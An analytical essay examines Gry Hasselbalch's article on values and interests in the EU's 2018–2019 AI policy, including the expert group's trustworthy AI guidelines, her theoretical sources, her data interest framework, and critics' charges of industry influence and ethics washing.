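# Gry Hasselbalch's "Culture by design": a reading of the values and interests in European AI policy, 2018–2019

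## What European policy did Hasselbalch study, and what part did she play in it?

*Culture by design* is an article by the Danish data ethics scholar Gry Hasselbalch on the artificial intelligence (AI) policy the European Union (EU) drew up in 2018 and 2019. The journal First Monday published it in December 2020; a working paper had been online since February. Hasselbalch reads the policy documents as an attempt to write European values into the way engineers build AI. She calls this "cultural positioning", meaning that Europe's institutions claimed a set of values as their own to influence how the technology developed. The result was called "trustworthy AI", which she describes as Europe's "third way" in a race with the United States and China.

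Hasselbalch helped shape the policy she studied. In 2015 she co-founded DataEthics.eu, which campaigns for ethical uses of data. While she was a doctoral fellow at the University of Copenhagen, from 2017 to 2020, she also sat on the group of experts that wrote two of the main documents her article examines.

### The Commission and its experts

The European Commission is the EU's executive arm and drafts its legislation. It can also set out policy without proposing a law, in a "communication", a paper that every commissioner's office and every department has to agree to. It takes advice from expert groups, of which it had around 700 in 2019. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the AI group at the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that these groups write opinions and reports, that the Commission uses as much of this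 work as it likes, and that an opinion or report rarely becomes the subject of a communication.

That group, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group), began work in June 2018. The Commission had picked 52 members from 28 countries, including philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, company representatives, consumer advocates and trade unionists. It asked them to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and then policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and the member states. They had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to finish them, and were to adopt the final text by consensus if possible. Nothing they wrote was binding. At the front of their *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), they printed a notice telling readers not to treat the contents as an official position of the Commission.

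Hasselbalch needs evidence from the Commission's own papers to show that the views of the 52 advisers became EU policy.

### From a first strategy to a promise of legislation

The earliest document Hasselbalch studied is a declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, which governments signed in Brussels on 10 April 2018. They agreed to work together on industrial capacity, the social and economic effects of AI, and a legal and ethical framework that builds on EU rights and values. Hasselbalch counts 25 member states among the signatories, but there were 24, plus Norway, which is outside the EU. The error may come from the European Commission's notice *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which refers to "25 European countries" under that headline.

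The first strategy, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), came two weeks later. Most of it is about money and industry. The Commission estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It wanted public and private spending in the EU to total at least €20 billion from 2018 to 2020, and more than that every year in the following decade.

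Values are more prominent in this document than Hasselbalch suggests when she finds them only at its margin, as a brief "concern". An ethical and legal framework based on the Union's values is one of the strategy's three stated aims and has its own chapter. The Commission already wrote in the strategy that the EU's values gave it a "competitive edge", and returned to them in the conclusion. But the strategy gives those values little content beyond existing law, such as the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which was then a month from taking effect. The Commission left the rest to ethics guidelines that others would draft.

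The expert group discussed values and competition together from its first meeting. According to minutes that Hasselbalch quotes, the chair said Europe had to shape AI "to its own purpose and values" and also create a competitive environment for investment. A Commission representative added that "AI cannot be imposed on us".

In December 2018 the European Commission presented a plan it had worked out with the member states, all of which had by then signed the declaration. The *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gave the policy a slogan, AI "made in Europe", and its annex, the *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), contains the actions. In the annex, the Commission wrote that leadership on ethics could become a competitive advantage for European businesses, and that "ethics by design", building ethical principles into a product from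 the start of its design, would be a key principle of the coming guidelines. Hasselbalch thinks the attention to design made the guidelines distinctive. The idea was in the Commission's plan eleven days before the expert group published a draft, though Commission staff attended the group's meetings and could have picked it up there.

The draft ethics guidelines appeared on 18 December 2018 and drew more than 500 comments. The expert group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. On its page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the Commission summarised the group's definition of trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is both technical and social, since a system can do harm even when its makers mean well. The draft definition had only two parts, with law and ethics together in the first. Commenters complained that this blurred the two, and Smuha reports that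 a small legal task force then separated them.

From fundamental rights the group drew four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and from these it derived seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight.** AI should help people make their own choices, with human supervision suited to the use.
- **Technical robustness and safety.** Systems need resistance to attack, a fall-back plan, accuracy and reproducible results.
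- **Privacy and data governance.** This covers people's control over their own data, the quality and integrity of data sets, and rules on access.
- **Transparency.** Developers should keep records of how a system reaches its decisions and explain them as far as possible, and users should know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The aim is to avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible and consult the people they affect.
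- **Societal and environmental well-being.** Developers should consider effects on the environment, social life and democracy.
- **Accountability.** Auditors should be able to examine a system, and people it harms should have a way to obtain redress.

Each requirement comes with questions that developers can ask about a project. Hasselbalch thinks this assessment list set the guidelines apart from more abstract codes. How strictly to apply the requirements depends on the case. The Commission compares a system that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer.

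The European Commission made that comparison in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a communication published the same day as the guidelines. The Commission supported the seven requirements, described them as based on European values, and encouraged developers and users to apply them. It also announced a trial of the assessment list, which began that June. The guidelines still created no legal obligations, as the Commission repeated.

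Smuha explains that such a quick endorsement was unusual. Few expert reports get a communication at all, and agreement across the whole Commission often takes longer than the few weeks it took here. Hasselbalch relies on this account to show that the Commission took over the expert group's work, but she calls the agreement "almost immediate", where Smuha wrote that it was reached "relatively swiftly". She also leaves out Smuha's remark that the endorsement was "not very surprising", because the group's members already represented many of the interests that the Commission's departments would have raised, and a communication spared the Commission a stream of questions about the guidelines' status. If Smuha is right, the speed was due in good part to administrative convenience and is weaker evidence of a new commitment to ethics than Hasselbalch suggests.

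The policy recommendations, published on 26 June 2019, went further towards law. The expert group asked policymakers to consider compulsory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. It also wanted a single European market for trustworthy AI, and wanted public bodies to promote such AI through their purchasing. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, then promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within 100 days of taking office. Hasselbalch treats this promise as the culmination of the process and places it at the end of 2019, although Smuha had already cited it in a paper that August. Within the 100 days, the Commission published a White Paper for consultation but did not propose a bill.

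The Commission's changing use of "human-centric" supports Hasselbalch's view that values became more prominent between the first strategy in 2018 and the communication of April 2019, though she does not use this evidence. In the strategy, the Commission wrote of a "human-centric, inclusive approach" in a passage about investing in workers' skills. A year later, it put "human-centric" in the title of the communication and described the whole 2018 strategy that way. The term had by then acquired a philosophical meaning in the guidelines, where it stands for the principle that the individual human being's interests come before other interests. Politicians also used ethics as a selling point. Commission Vice-President Andrus Ansip, quoted in the news report *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019), called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" that could give Europe a competitive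 advantage.

The comparison favors her thesis, though, because it sets a general economic strategy against a paper that the Commission wrote to respond to ethics guidelines. The coordinated plan, which is closer in kind to the first strategy, still puts investment ahead of ethics. Values gained prominence, a vocabulary and a set of requirements that year, but they had been part of the sales pitch from the beginning.

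### From "Trusted AI" to "Trustworthy AI"

The expert group first used "Trusted AI" as the working title for the guidelines. That term appears in the report of its workshop of 20 September 2018, but the cover of the draft of 18 December has "Trustworthy AI", so the group probably changed the title in the three months between. The Commission used both words in its coordinated plan of 7 December. The governments that signed *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* had already undertaken to contribute to the "trustworthiness" of AI, giving security, safety and accountability as examples, so the new word did not originate with the group.

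Hasselbalch considers the change of title important. In her account, it grew out of discussions about the values inherent in the design of AI, and it expressed the group's conclusion that trust was not enough and that the EU had to make trustworthiness part of the "technology culture" of AI innovation. In a footnote, she says she suggested the new title after a conversation with Sille Obelitz Søe, a philosopher of information at Copenhagen.

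In a post on the DataEthics.eu site, Hasselbalch and Søe distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust, they write, is an attitude of the person who trusts, like hope or belief, and it always carries a risk of betrayal. People may trust a developer because its public relations are excellent, or because its product is convenient and already part of daily life, but neither is a good reason. Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. A party is trustworthy, and trust in it is warranted, only if it is competent at what others rely on it to do and committed to doing it. A company can therefore win trust by persuasion, but to become trustworthy it may have to change its design, practices or business model. In their view, distrust can even be healthy, because it leads people to question bad practice.

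The distinction is sound, but the post is poor evidence of the expert group's reasons. It dates from September 2019, nine months after the new title appeared and five after the final guidelines. The workshop report that Hasselbalch quotes does not settle what those reasons were either. It calls for "a human-oriented and ethical mind-set" among those who work with AI, at every stage, but as a way to achieve "Trusted AI", so the interest in developers' practice came before the new word.

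In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI justified the new term, "trustworthy AI", largely by its effect on the public. The group made trustworthy AI its "north star" because people would reap the full benefits of the technology only if they could trust it. Trustworthiness still mattered because of the user's attitude, from which Hasselbalch and Søe wanted to shift the emphasis. The final text is closer to their position. Critics had objected that trust exists between people and makes no sense when applied to a machine. Smuha recounts that the group responded with a paragraph that extends trustworthiness to all the actors and processes around a system, including the people who develop and deploy it.

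### An insider's evidence

Hasselbalch describes her method as a qualitative reading of the declaration, the strategy, the coordinated plan, the April 2019 communication and, above all, the expert group's two reports. She also uses public minutes and records of the group's meetings, and speeches that Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, gave in Helsinki in 2018 and Brussels in 2019. Her own participation informs the whole reading. Readers cannot check that participation in the same way as the documents, and she reports no interviews with other members that might make up for this.

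As a member of the group, Hasselbalch knew things that the papers alone don't show. An outsider could have found both titles in the record and taken the difference for a matter of polish, but she knew that the change came out of a discussion and who had suggested it. Her membership also creates a risk, because part of her case for a distinctively European approach to design rests on a change that she proposed, for reasons that she co-wrote, and she is the main source for its importance. The change appears in the body of the article as the group's conclusion, so a reader who skips the notes will miss her part in it.

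Her commitments predate the group. The European Commission's biographical page *Gry Hasselbalch* lists her 2016 book *Data Ethics – The New Competitive Advantage*, published two years before the Commission's first AI strategy, and records that she later led international outreach for an EU initiative on human-centric AI. She was well placed to notice the idea of ethics as an advantage in Commission papers, and perhaps inclined to give it a lot of weight.

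Hasselbalch declares her membership of the group in the introduction, and she shows independence from the Commission by criticising its 2020 strategy for treating values mostly as a matter of legal compliance. However, the article does not discuss how her role may have affected her choice of passages or the importance she attached to them. Smuha cannot provide an outside view either, because she coordinated the group.

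## How does she find values and interests in policy documents?

Hasselbalch came to the policy documents with a theory she had built from the work of the historian Thomas Hughes, the cultural critic Raymond Williams, the philosopher James Moor and the sociologist Harry Collins. Roughly, the theory is that the people invested in a technology set its direction, so a public body that states its values early may be able to change that direction.

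### From power grids to policy papers

Hughes studied how Western countries built their electricity systems between 1880 and 1930. Manufacturers, utilities, banks, research laboratories, university departments and regulators all had a stake in electric power, and together they gave it what he called "momentum". Engineers adapted the technology to local institutions, so each region developed its own "technological style". Where old and new systems coexisted, their backers fought in politics and law as well as in engineering. In Hasselbalch's summary, competing cultures then had to convert to the dominant one or perish. Hughes also thought that stating goals mattered more for a young system than for an old one. Hasselbalch classes AI as a young system in European society, so the wording of a 2018 strategy might matter.

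Hughes wrote in 1987 that technological systems "acquire momentum", meaning that they do so as they grow and consolidate. Hasselbalch, however, writes that they "require" it, and she describes an AI momentum in the same years that she calls AI young. If momentum comes late, Europe was stating its goals at a good time. But if AI already had momentum by 2018, others had set much of its direction, as her own remarks about a global data infrastructure built on foreign "data cultures" suggest. Her use of the theory is also hard to check, because she cites page 198 of Hughes's 1987 chapter and page 344 of Collins's, but her reference list puts both chapters at pages 51–82.

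Williams, a founder of British cultural studies, described culture as "a whole way of life" in which people learn the meanings their society already has and also offer and test new ones. In European AI policy, the inherited meanings include the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the General Data Protection Regulation. The new ones come from arguments about what those laws should mean for machines that need vast amounts of data.

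In his 1985 essay "What Is Computer Ethics?", Moor predicted that people would first ask how well computers worked and later, once computers had changed institutions, ask about the nature and value of things. Computers create "policy vacuums", situations that existing rules don't cover well, and these force people to work out what they value. Moor attributes this pressure to the technology, whereas Hughes focuses on negotiation among social groups. Hasselbalch leans towards Hughes. She needs his approach because the arrival of computers cannot by itself explain why Europe's institutions chose to call their values European.

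Collins wrote about attempts to put experts' knowledge into computer programs. Much of an expert's skill is tacit, meaning the expert can use it but has trouble putting it into words. Putting it into words changes the skill, and this depends on a "cultural ambience" that includes wider politics. Hasselbalch extends the point to AI developers, whose ways of collecting and classifying data reflect ideas they seldom state. If officials or standard-setters state those ideas, or propose others, developers may work differently.

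Together, these claims imply that a policy that spells out values is an attempt to steer the technology. The argument works better for a list of questions for developers than for the Charter. Such a list could well expose habits that nobody had examined. But the Charter was explicit long before anyone drafted an AI strategy, so Collins's point about tacit skill gives little reason to expect much from repeating it. The theory also can't show that an attempt to steer succeeded. Hasselbalch accepts this, writing that she did not set out to predict how Europe would adopt AI.

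Hasselbalch had made an earlier version of this argument about data protection in *Making sense of data ethics* (2019). There she used Moor, Williams and Hughes to explain why European governments were setting up data ethics committees just after passing a major data protection law. She saw the committees as "spaces of negotiation" between interests, where policymakers also positioned themselves against a perceived threat to European values. One of her examples is a 2016 speech in which the president of the European Parliament compared the values embedded in new technology to a "wrecking ball".

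The same article proposes a "data ethics of power", a framework for showing how big data systems distribute power and for finding laws, designs and business practices that would shift it towards human beings. Hasselbalch is open about taking a side, and argues that no definition of data ethics in policymaking is free of values and politics. She takes the same side in the 2020 article. In its conclusion, she suggests that Europe's cultural positioning was an ethical choice made in response to how the dominant technology companies handled data.

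### Four kinds of evidence

Hasselbalch sorts her evidence into four "cultural components". She calls the first the cultural context, meaning the wider situation in which a technology gains momentum. Her main passage comes from the policy recommendations, where the expert group divided digitalisation into three waves: networks, big data and then AI. The group thought AI could raise European economic activity by close to 20 percent by 2030, and called data an "indispensable raw material" for it. Commissioner Mariya Gabriel, speaking in Helsinki in October 2018, said that data was everywhere and that everyone in her audience had a part in defining a European vision. These passages show that policymakers saw AI largely as a matter of data and believed they could still influence it.

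But two of the quotations need correcting. The experts wrote that the age of big data drove the second wave, as Hasselbalch's own long quotation shows, but a few paragraphs later she attaches the phrase to the third. This error is minor, since she also quotes the group's statement that most recent advances in AI came from deep learning on big data. More seriously, she writes that the group described the EU as "a pivotal player in the data economy", which sounds like a judgment about Europe's economic weight. In the summary of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, the phrase describes a role the group expected the EU institutions and member states to play, along with buying trustworthy AI and setting standards.

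The cultural foundation is the framework of values. Hasselbalch quotes the ethics guidelines, in which the expert group rooted fundamental rights in human dignity and gave the human being a "moral status of primacy". She takes this "human-centric approach" to mean that the individual's interests prevail over other societal interests. This reading goes further than the sentence she quotes. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine that she cited in 2019, does contain such a ranking, putting the human being above "the sole interests of society or science".

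The expert group weakened its definition of a human-centric approach as it worked. In the draft of December 2018, the approach strives to ensure that human values are "always the primary consideration". In the final guidelines, they are "central" to how people develop and use AI. Hasselbalch quotes the first wording in 2019 and the second in a companion article, *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence* (2021), but doesn't compare them. This seems a missed opportunity, because Williams's account of culture would lead a reader to look for such a change, and it would have complicated her story of a steadily growing emphasis on values.

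She also says the human-centric approach offers ways of "resolving" conflicts of interest. Treating ethical technology as a competitive advantage is supposed to reconcile ethics with data-driven business. Human involvement and retraining address the fear of automation, and a preference for non-personal data in services sold between companies reduces the risk to privacy. "Resolving" is too strong a word, because an offer of training for another job does not meet the interest of a worker who wants to keep an existing one.

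Her third component, the technological data culture, consists of the skills, knowledge and methods that developers share. The expert group devoted a section of its policy recommendations to skills and education, including "socio-cultural skills" as well as technical ones, and called for AI education at every level. Gabriel made a similar case in Brussels in 2019, when she recommended adopting AI with "a decisive, yes, but" and proposed investing in digital skills to deal with its social impact.

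The assessment list is probably the best evidence for Hasselbalch's thesis, yet she quotes none of its questions in 2020. In 2021 she quotes one, on whether developers have set up ways to measure a system's environmental impact, including the type of energy its data centres use. A team that had never considered electricity part of its job would have to start thinking about it, but could measure the impact and answer yes without changing anything else.

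The last component is the cultural data space, by which she means infrastructure. Hughes had connected technological style with regions and nations, but data now crosses borders, and Europeans' data may sit in systems designed under other laws. In response, the expert group proposed treating "European data-sharing infrastructures as public utility infrastructures" and designing them with privacy, inclusion and accessibility in mind. It also warned against "digital dependency on non-European providers". Hasselbalch reads this as an effort to transfer European values into technology in response to a foreign threat. The warning does mention cloud services that respect European norms and values, but the harms it lists are economic and security risks, such as exposed datasets and intellectual property, stifled innovation and weaker hardware development. Her reading therefore depends on a small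 part of the warning.

### What is a data interest?

Hasselbalch calls the 2020 article a "data interest analysis" in its subtitle but does not define the term in the article. *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence* defines a data interest as "an intention or a motive" that designers turn into "specific properties of a data technology". Those properties arrange data in ways that support certain interests in it. The definition is slightly circular, and her examples suggest a broader meaning.

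One of Hasselbalch's examples is Predictim, an app that analysed babysitters' social media posts and gave parents a report with a risk score. The developers wanted more data to improve the software, and the parents wanted the report. The babysitters might have wanted to keep their posts private, or at least to read what the app said about them, but only the parents could see the report. Facebook and Twitter also had an interest in the posts, and banned the app. Hasselbalch counts the babysitters' interest as a data interest even though nobody had built it into Predictim. The simplest way to think of a data interest is therefore as a stake in data that a system's design can serve or frustrate.

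Hasselbalch's approach draws heavily on value sensitive design, a method that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the 1990s to address conflicts of values while a technology is still being designed. She adds a comparison with economic theories of agency. A house seller relies on an estate agent, who may know things the seller doesn't. People likewise rely on AI systems to handle information for them, and the design of the system determines who knows what.

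From the ethics guidelines she derives five themes, each with questions for designers:

| Theme | What designers should ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data as resource | Who provides the data, who wants it, and how does the human being benefit? | An employer wants data on job searches from employees' social media. Employees and their union want a limit. |
| Data as power | Who gains or loses power through access to the data? | Journalists investigating COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, never obtained the company's specific calculations. |
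| Data as regulator | Does the design advance the values behind the law, or barely comply with it? | A business wants to track people, while data protection law calls for collecting as little as possible. |
| Data as eyes | Who can see how the system uses data, and what does the system itself "see"? | A welfare office gives its caseworkers a dashboard that benefit recipients cannot use. |
| Data as risk | Who or what is at risk, and who wants to manage that risk? | An anti-terrorism officer may regard end-to-end encryption as risky. A private individual wants data kept safe from intruders. |

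The welfare dashboard is the clearest of these. It shows caseworkers general statistics, signs of fraud and a risk score for each recipient, so the design serves their work and the institution's wish to control spending. Hasselbalch suggests an alternative in which recipients can see their own data, correct mistakes and adapt the services they receive. This would change the balance of power even if the system used the same data and model. She doesn't settle how much recipients should see. Someone who knew what raised a fraud score could correct an error, but could also learn to avoid detection. Her framework puts the individual first, but she doesn't explain what to do when openness to one person undermines a check that protects public money.

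Her longest example is IEEE P7006, a draft technical standard for AI assistants that manage people's data for them. Its principles include a "kill switch" for stopping or reversing the assistant's actions and a readable record of how the assistant reached each decision. Hasselbalch states in a note that she was vice chair of the group writing the standard, so this is another example from work she took part in.

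### Who wants Europe's shared data?

The 2021 questions are also useful for examining the recommendation to treat data-sharing infrastructure as a public utility, although Hasselbalch doesn't apply them to it. A public utility, such as a water network, is open to many users on regulated terms. Small AI companies and university researchers would benefit because they rarely have as much data as the large platforms. Common formats, low prices and broad access rights would serve them best. Companies that already held valuable data would lose the advantage of exclusive access.

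The people the data describes may want something different, such as consent rules, a record of who has used their data and a way to withdraw it. Developers would then have less data. European cloud companies would gain from a rule that the data stay in Europe. Foreign providers would lose business, and European developers might lose access to the more powerful platforms of Google or Amazon, which Hasselbalch describes in 2021 as tempting but requiring them to share data.

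Suppose a hospital joins such a system. A researcher wants complete records covering many years, while a patient wants the hospital to release as little as possible. One compromise is to run the researcher's program inside the hospital and release only the results. That protects the patient better than handing over copies, but a company that wants the raw records to train other products wouldn't get them. Even the "human interest" can differ between patients, because someone with a rare disease may be eager for researchers to use everything.

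The expert group asked for "due consideration" of privacy, inclusion and accessibility, which leaves open what should happen when privacy and access conflict. Hasselbalch quotes the phrase but moves straight to contrasting Europe with foreign providers. As a result, she mostly overlooks conflicts among Europeans and treats them as having a single interest.

### Could another reader repeat the analysis?

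The two articles differ mainly in what they read and whose interests they look for. In 2020 Hasselbalch follows a policy process through several documents, meetings and speeches, and looks for the interest of Europe as a whole. In 2021 she sets the process aside, works from the text of the ethics guidelines and asks about the interests of employers, developers, benefit recipients and other groups. The later article better shows who wins and loses from a design, but it can't explain how the policy came about.

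*A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence* also has a clearer method, which another reader could at least try to follow. In a note, Hasselbalch explains that she searched the guidelines for metaphors about data, following the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. She connected these with metaphors common in public debate, grouped the text around them, and asked which interests each metaphor represented and how the guidelines balanced those interests.

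That reader might not arrive at the same five themes. "Data as resource" has plenty of support, because the guidelines often mention people collecting data, extracting it and putting it into systems. "Data as regulator" has much less. Most of her passages for it are about AI systems and the law, and the idea that technical design can act as a kind of law comes from the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Joel Reidenberg. She also uses one sentence, on the information people need to contest a decision, as evidence for both power and regulation. This would matter if someone wanted to count how often each interest appeared, but it may not matter much for a set of prompts, and she offers the themes as a "compass" rather than a complete framework.

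Hasselbalch gives no rule for choosing passages for her 2020 "qualitative reading" and no coding scheme (a list of categories with rules for assigning passages to them). The four components come largely from her theory. A researcher looking for a cultural context and a cultural foundation will probably find them in any long government strategy, and Hasselbalch does not say what kind of passage would have counted against her reading.

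What Hasselbalch finds depends heavily on which passages she selects, as the expert group's first meeting shows. She quotes the chair's remark about values and competition. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the AI HLG 1st meeting on 27th June 2018* (2018), the chair also presented three pillars, with the ethical and legal framework listed last, and spoke of closing the investment gap with global competitors. Her quotation isn't misleading, since it includes investment. But someone who started with the chair's other remarks could just as easily describe a "culture" of catching up.

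The policy recommendations raise the same problem on a larger scale. The High-Level Expert Group on AI made 33 recommendations and arranged its subject under eight headings. Hasselbalch's third and fourth components draw mostly on skills and data infrastructure, and her four components barely cover the private sector and funding. A fairer test would be to sort all 33 recommendations by their main purpose and report how many fit none of her components. Interpretive research doesn't have to work like that, and close reading can reveal things that counting would miss. Without a check like this, though, her article can show that a cultural reading of the policy is possible, but not how much of the policy that reading covers.

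Hasselbalch presents the human-centric approach's emphasis on the individual as culturally specific, but she never asks whose point of view it leaves out. Her own sources should have prompted that question. She quotes Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who study classification systems, on how every standard "valorizes some point of view and silences another". She also cites Charles Ess, a scholar of digital ethics, for the observation that Western ethics treats the individual as the main moral agent. Because the human-centric approach is organised around individual control, it would give less support to, for instance, a community that wanted to decide together how others may use its members' data.

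## Did values drive the policy, or markets and industry?

Hasselbalch gives European values a "key role" in the policy, alongside the race for investment and technology. Others who studied or helped write the same documents give the leading role to industry, or to the EU's tendency to create a single market in any area it deals with. They mostly reached these views without responding to her argument. The University of Copenhagen's page for her article lists only two citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature.

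### What happened to the red lines?

The best-known dissenter, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the expert group. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* excerpts the op-ed he published when the ethics guidelines came out. In it, he called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", and also the best text in the world on the subject. He called "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He thought the phrase was really about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". In a talk to university leaders, which Times Higher Education reported, he described ethics washing as cultivating ethical debate to delay or avoid regulation.

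His main evidence is what the group took out. In *No red lines*, an article that the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English, Klöver and Fanta report that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining what Europe should never do with AI. After several workshops they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines". The final guidelines contain neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and the group wrote of "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

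In EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), Metzinger said the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Industry members had delivered an ultimatum, he said: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

They were numerous enough for such a threat to matter. Klöver and Fanta count 26 representatives of companies and business associations among the 52 members, and four ethics experts. EUobserver also counts 26, but out of 56, perhaps because it includes people who joined later. Citing internal documents, it reports that the EU had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

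The group also cut a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might eventually become intelligent enough to act independently, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but did not want to ignore it. According to Klöver and Fanta, only a footnote survived, recording that some members saw superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks, while many others considered this unrealistic. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on text that the group didn't use. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his view that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed.

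This second deletion doesn't fit the story of an industry takeover very well. The members who threatened to withdraw over it were two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. EUobserver points out that Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, but Floridi replies that funders have no influence on his work. A sincere disagreement about whether such systems were realistic seems a simpler explanation.

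The account of the red lines comes mostly from people who lost the argument, Metzinger and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC. Pachl says that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

But some support comes from Hasselbalch, a member who was happy with the result. On the day of the launch, she wrote in *A human centric approach to AI* that the group had considered "red lines/critical concerns" from the outset, and that the guidelines now described them "in very general terms". She wanted Europe to "draw a line" in several areas, possibly including technology that merges the human brain with AI, and expected the policy recommendations to be more specific.

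Her 2020 article discusses neither deletion. She comes closest when she remarks that the members' interests were a constant topic of public argument, and when she mentions citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as areas where the policy recommendations called for new laws. Her silence on long-term risks follows from her definition of AI as automated, data-intensive decision-making, which sets aside the question of "intelligence" and leaves little room for a worry about superintelligence. That definition doesn't explain her silence on the red lines, since scoring citizens and recognising faces are data processing by any definition. An analysis of data interests ought to examine a dispute over who may forbid them.

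### Who was satisfied with the guidelines?

In the same launch-day post, Hasselbalch defended the process. She thought the public had heard a "very simplistically" told story of industry against civil society, when both camps were diverse and had competing interests of their own. Bergmann's part in drafting the red lines supports this view. Hasselbalch judged the negotiation a success because, after twenty years of internet business, getting all the stakeholders to agree on "placing the human back into the centre" was an achievement. She also wanted ethics initiatives to stop being secretive and disclose "the conditions of negotiation and distribution of power". Her article, published twenty months later, was an obvious place to do that for her own group.

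Industry was pleased too. In DIGITALEUROPE's statement *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the result a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group and welcomed the trial of the assessment list as a way to avoid "unforeseen consequences of policy making". According to the statement, she was also co-rapporteur for that list, meaning she shared responsibility for drafting it.

Hasselbalch treats the list as the part of the guidelines where European values reach the practice of building AI. But the head of DIGITALEUROPE helped lead the drafting, and the association's members included Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, the dominant companies she thinks Europe was responding to. The questions may be no worse for that, since someone who knows how companies work may write questions that companies can answer, but it is hard to describe the list simply as Europe's answer to these firms.

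The evidence that this was ethics washing in Metzinger's sense is mixed. Klöver and Fanta report that the group put off further discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late, and that this suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the group still raised compulsory oversight in the policy recommendations. Although Pachl told EUobserver that the part on regulation was "rather watered-down", a group that industry fully controlled would probably have left it out.

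Metzinger never rejected the basic idea. In 2020, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that its few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". But they also praised the Commission for keeping trustworthiness as an ideal. A year later, Metzinger told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the European idea was exactly right, and that ethically trustworthy technology might put Europe ahead again after it had lost to the United States and China in some fields. He and Hasselbalch both believe that values can help sell technology, but they disagree about whether the guidelines kept enough of those values.

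### Was "trustworthy AI" deliberately vague?

Metzinger criticised the guidelines as "deliberately vague". Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) argue in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* that vagueness made agreement possible. They call "trustworthy AI" an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word so open in meaning that groups with conflicting demands can unite behind it. "Sustainability" is one of their examples. Some environmentalists take it to mean investing in energy-saving technology, others cutting energy use altogether, but they can campaign together as long as nobody settles which it means. Such coalitions are unequal, in that one member's version comes to stand for everyone's, which Laclau calls hegemony.

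In the ethics guidelines, they argue, the word unites lawyers, who want AI to be lawful, ethicists, who want it ethical, and an industry that wants it robust. Industry leads. They base this on particular passages:

- **Innovation comes first.** On page 9, the expert group wrote of the need "to best support AI development, deployment and use", and on page 4 it hoped producers would gain a competitive advantage from trustworthy AI. Ethics then acts as a "fire extinguisher" for harm that innovation causes.
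- **The group admits only some conflicts.** The section on tensions, on page 13, covers clashes between ethical principles and none between ethics and profit. Yet when Amazon's software for sorting job applications turned out to be biased against women, fairness was at odds with cheap screening. Page 35 of the policy recommendations foresees retraining for every second employee within four years, and gives little thought to workers who might oppose the technology.
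- **Companies assess themselves.** Page 25 recommends involving "all stakeholders in a company, organization or institution", and the assessment list asks "you" whether you have carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Only a manager could answer that.

The argument about self-assessment seems the strongest. Hasselbalch values the list because it makes developers state what they usually leave unsaid, but she overlooks that under a voluntary scheme they state it mainly to their own employers.

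The argument from page 9 is much weaker. The rest of the sentence that Stamboliev and Christiaens quote gives the purpose as "to ensure that everyone can thrive in an AI-based world". They conclude that AI innovation is the "ultimate end", but the group wrote in its policy recommendations, in a line that Hasselbalch quotes, that AI "is not an end in itself". They also match robustness with industry, which is doubtful because a consumer organisation wants products that don't fail at least as much as a manufacturer does.

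They limit their argument to one tension, mostly in one document. They think ethicists kept some bargaining power because industry needed their approval, and they would like ethicists to use it to fight openly over what "trustworthy" means.

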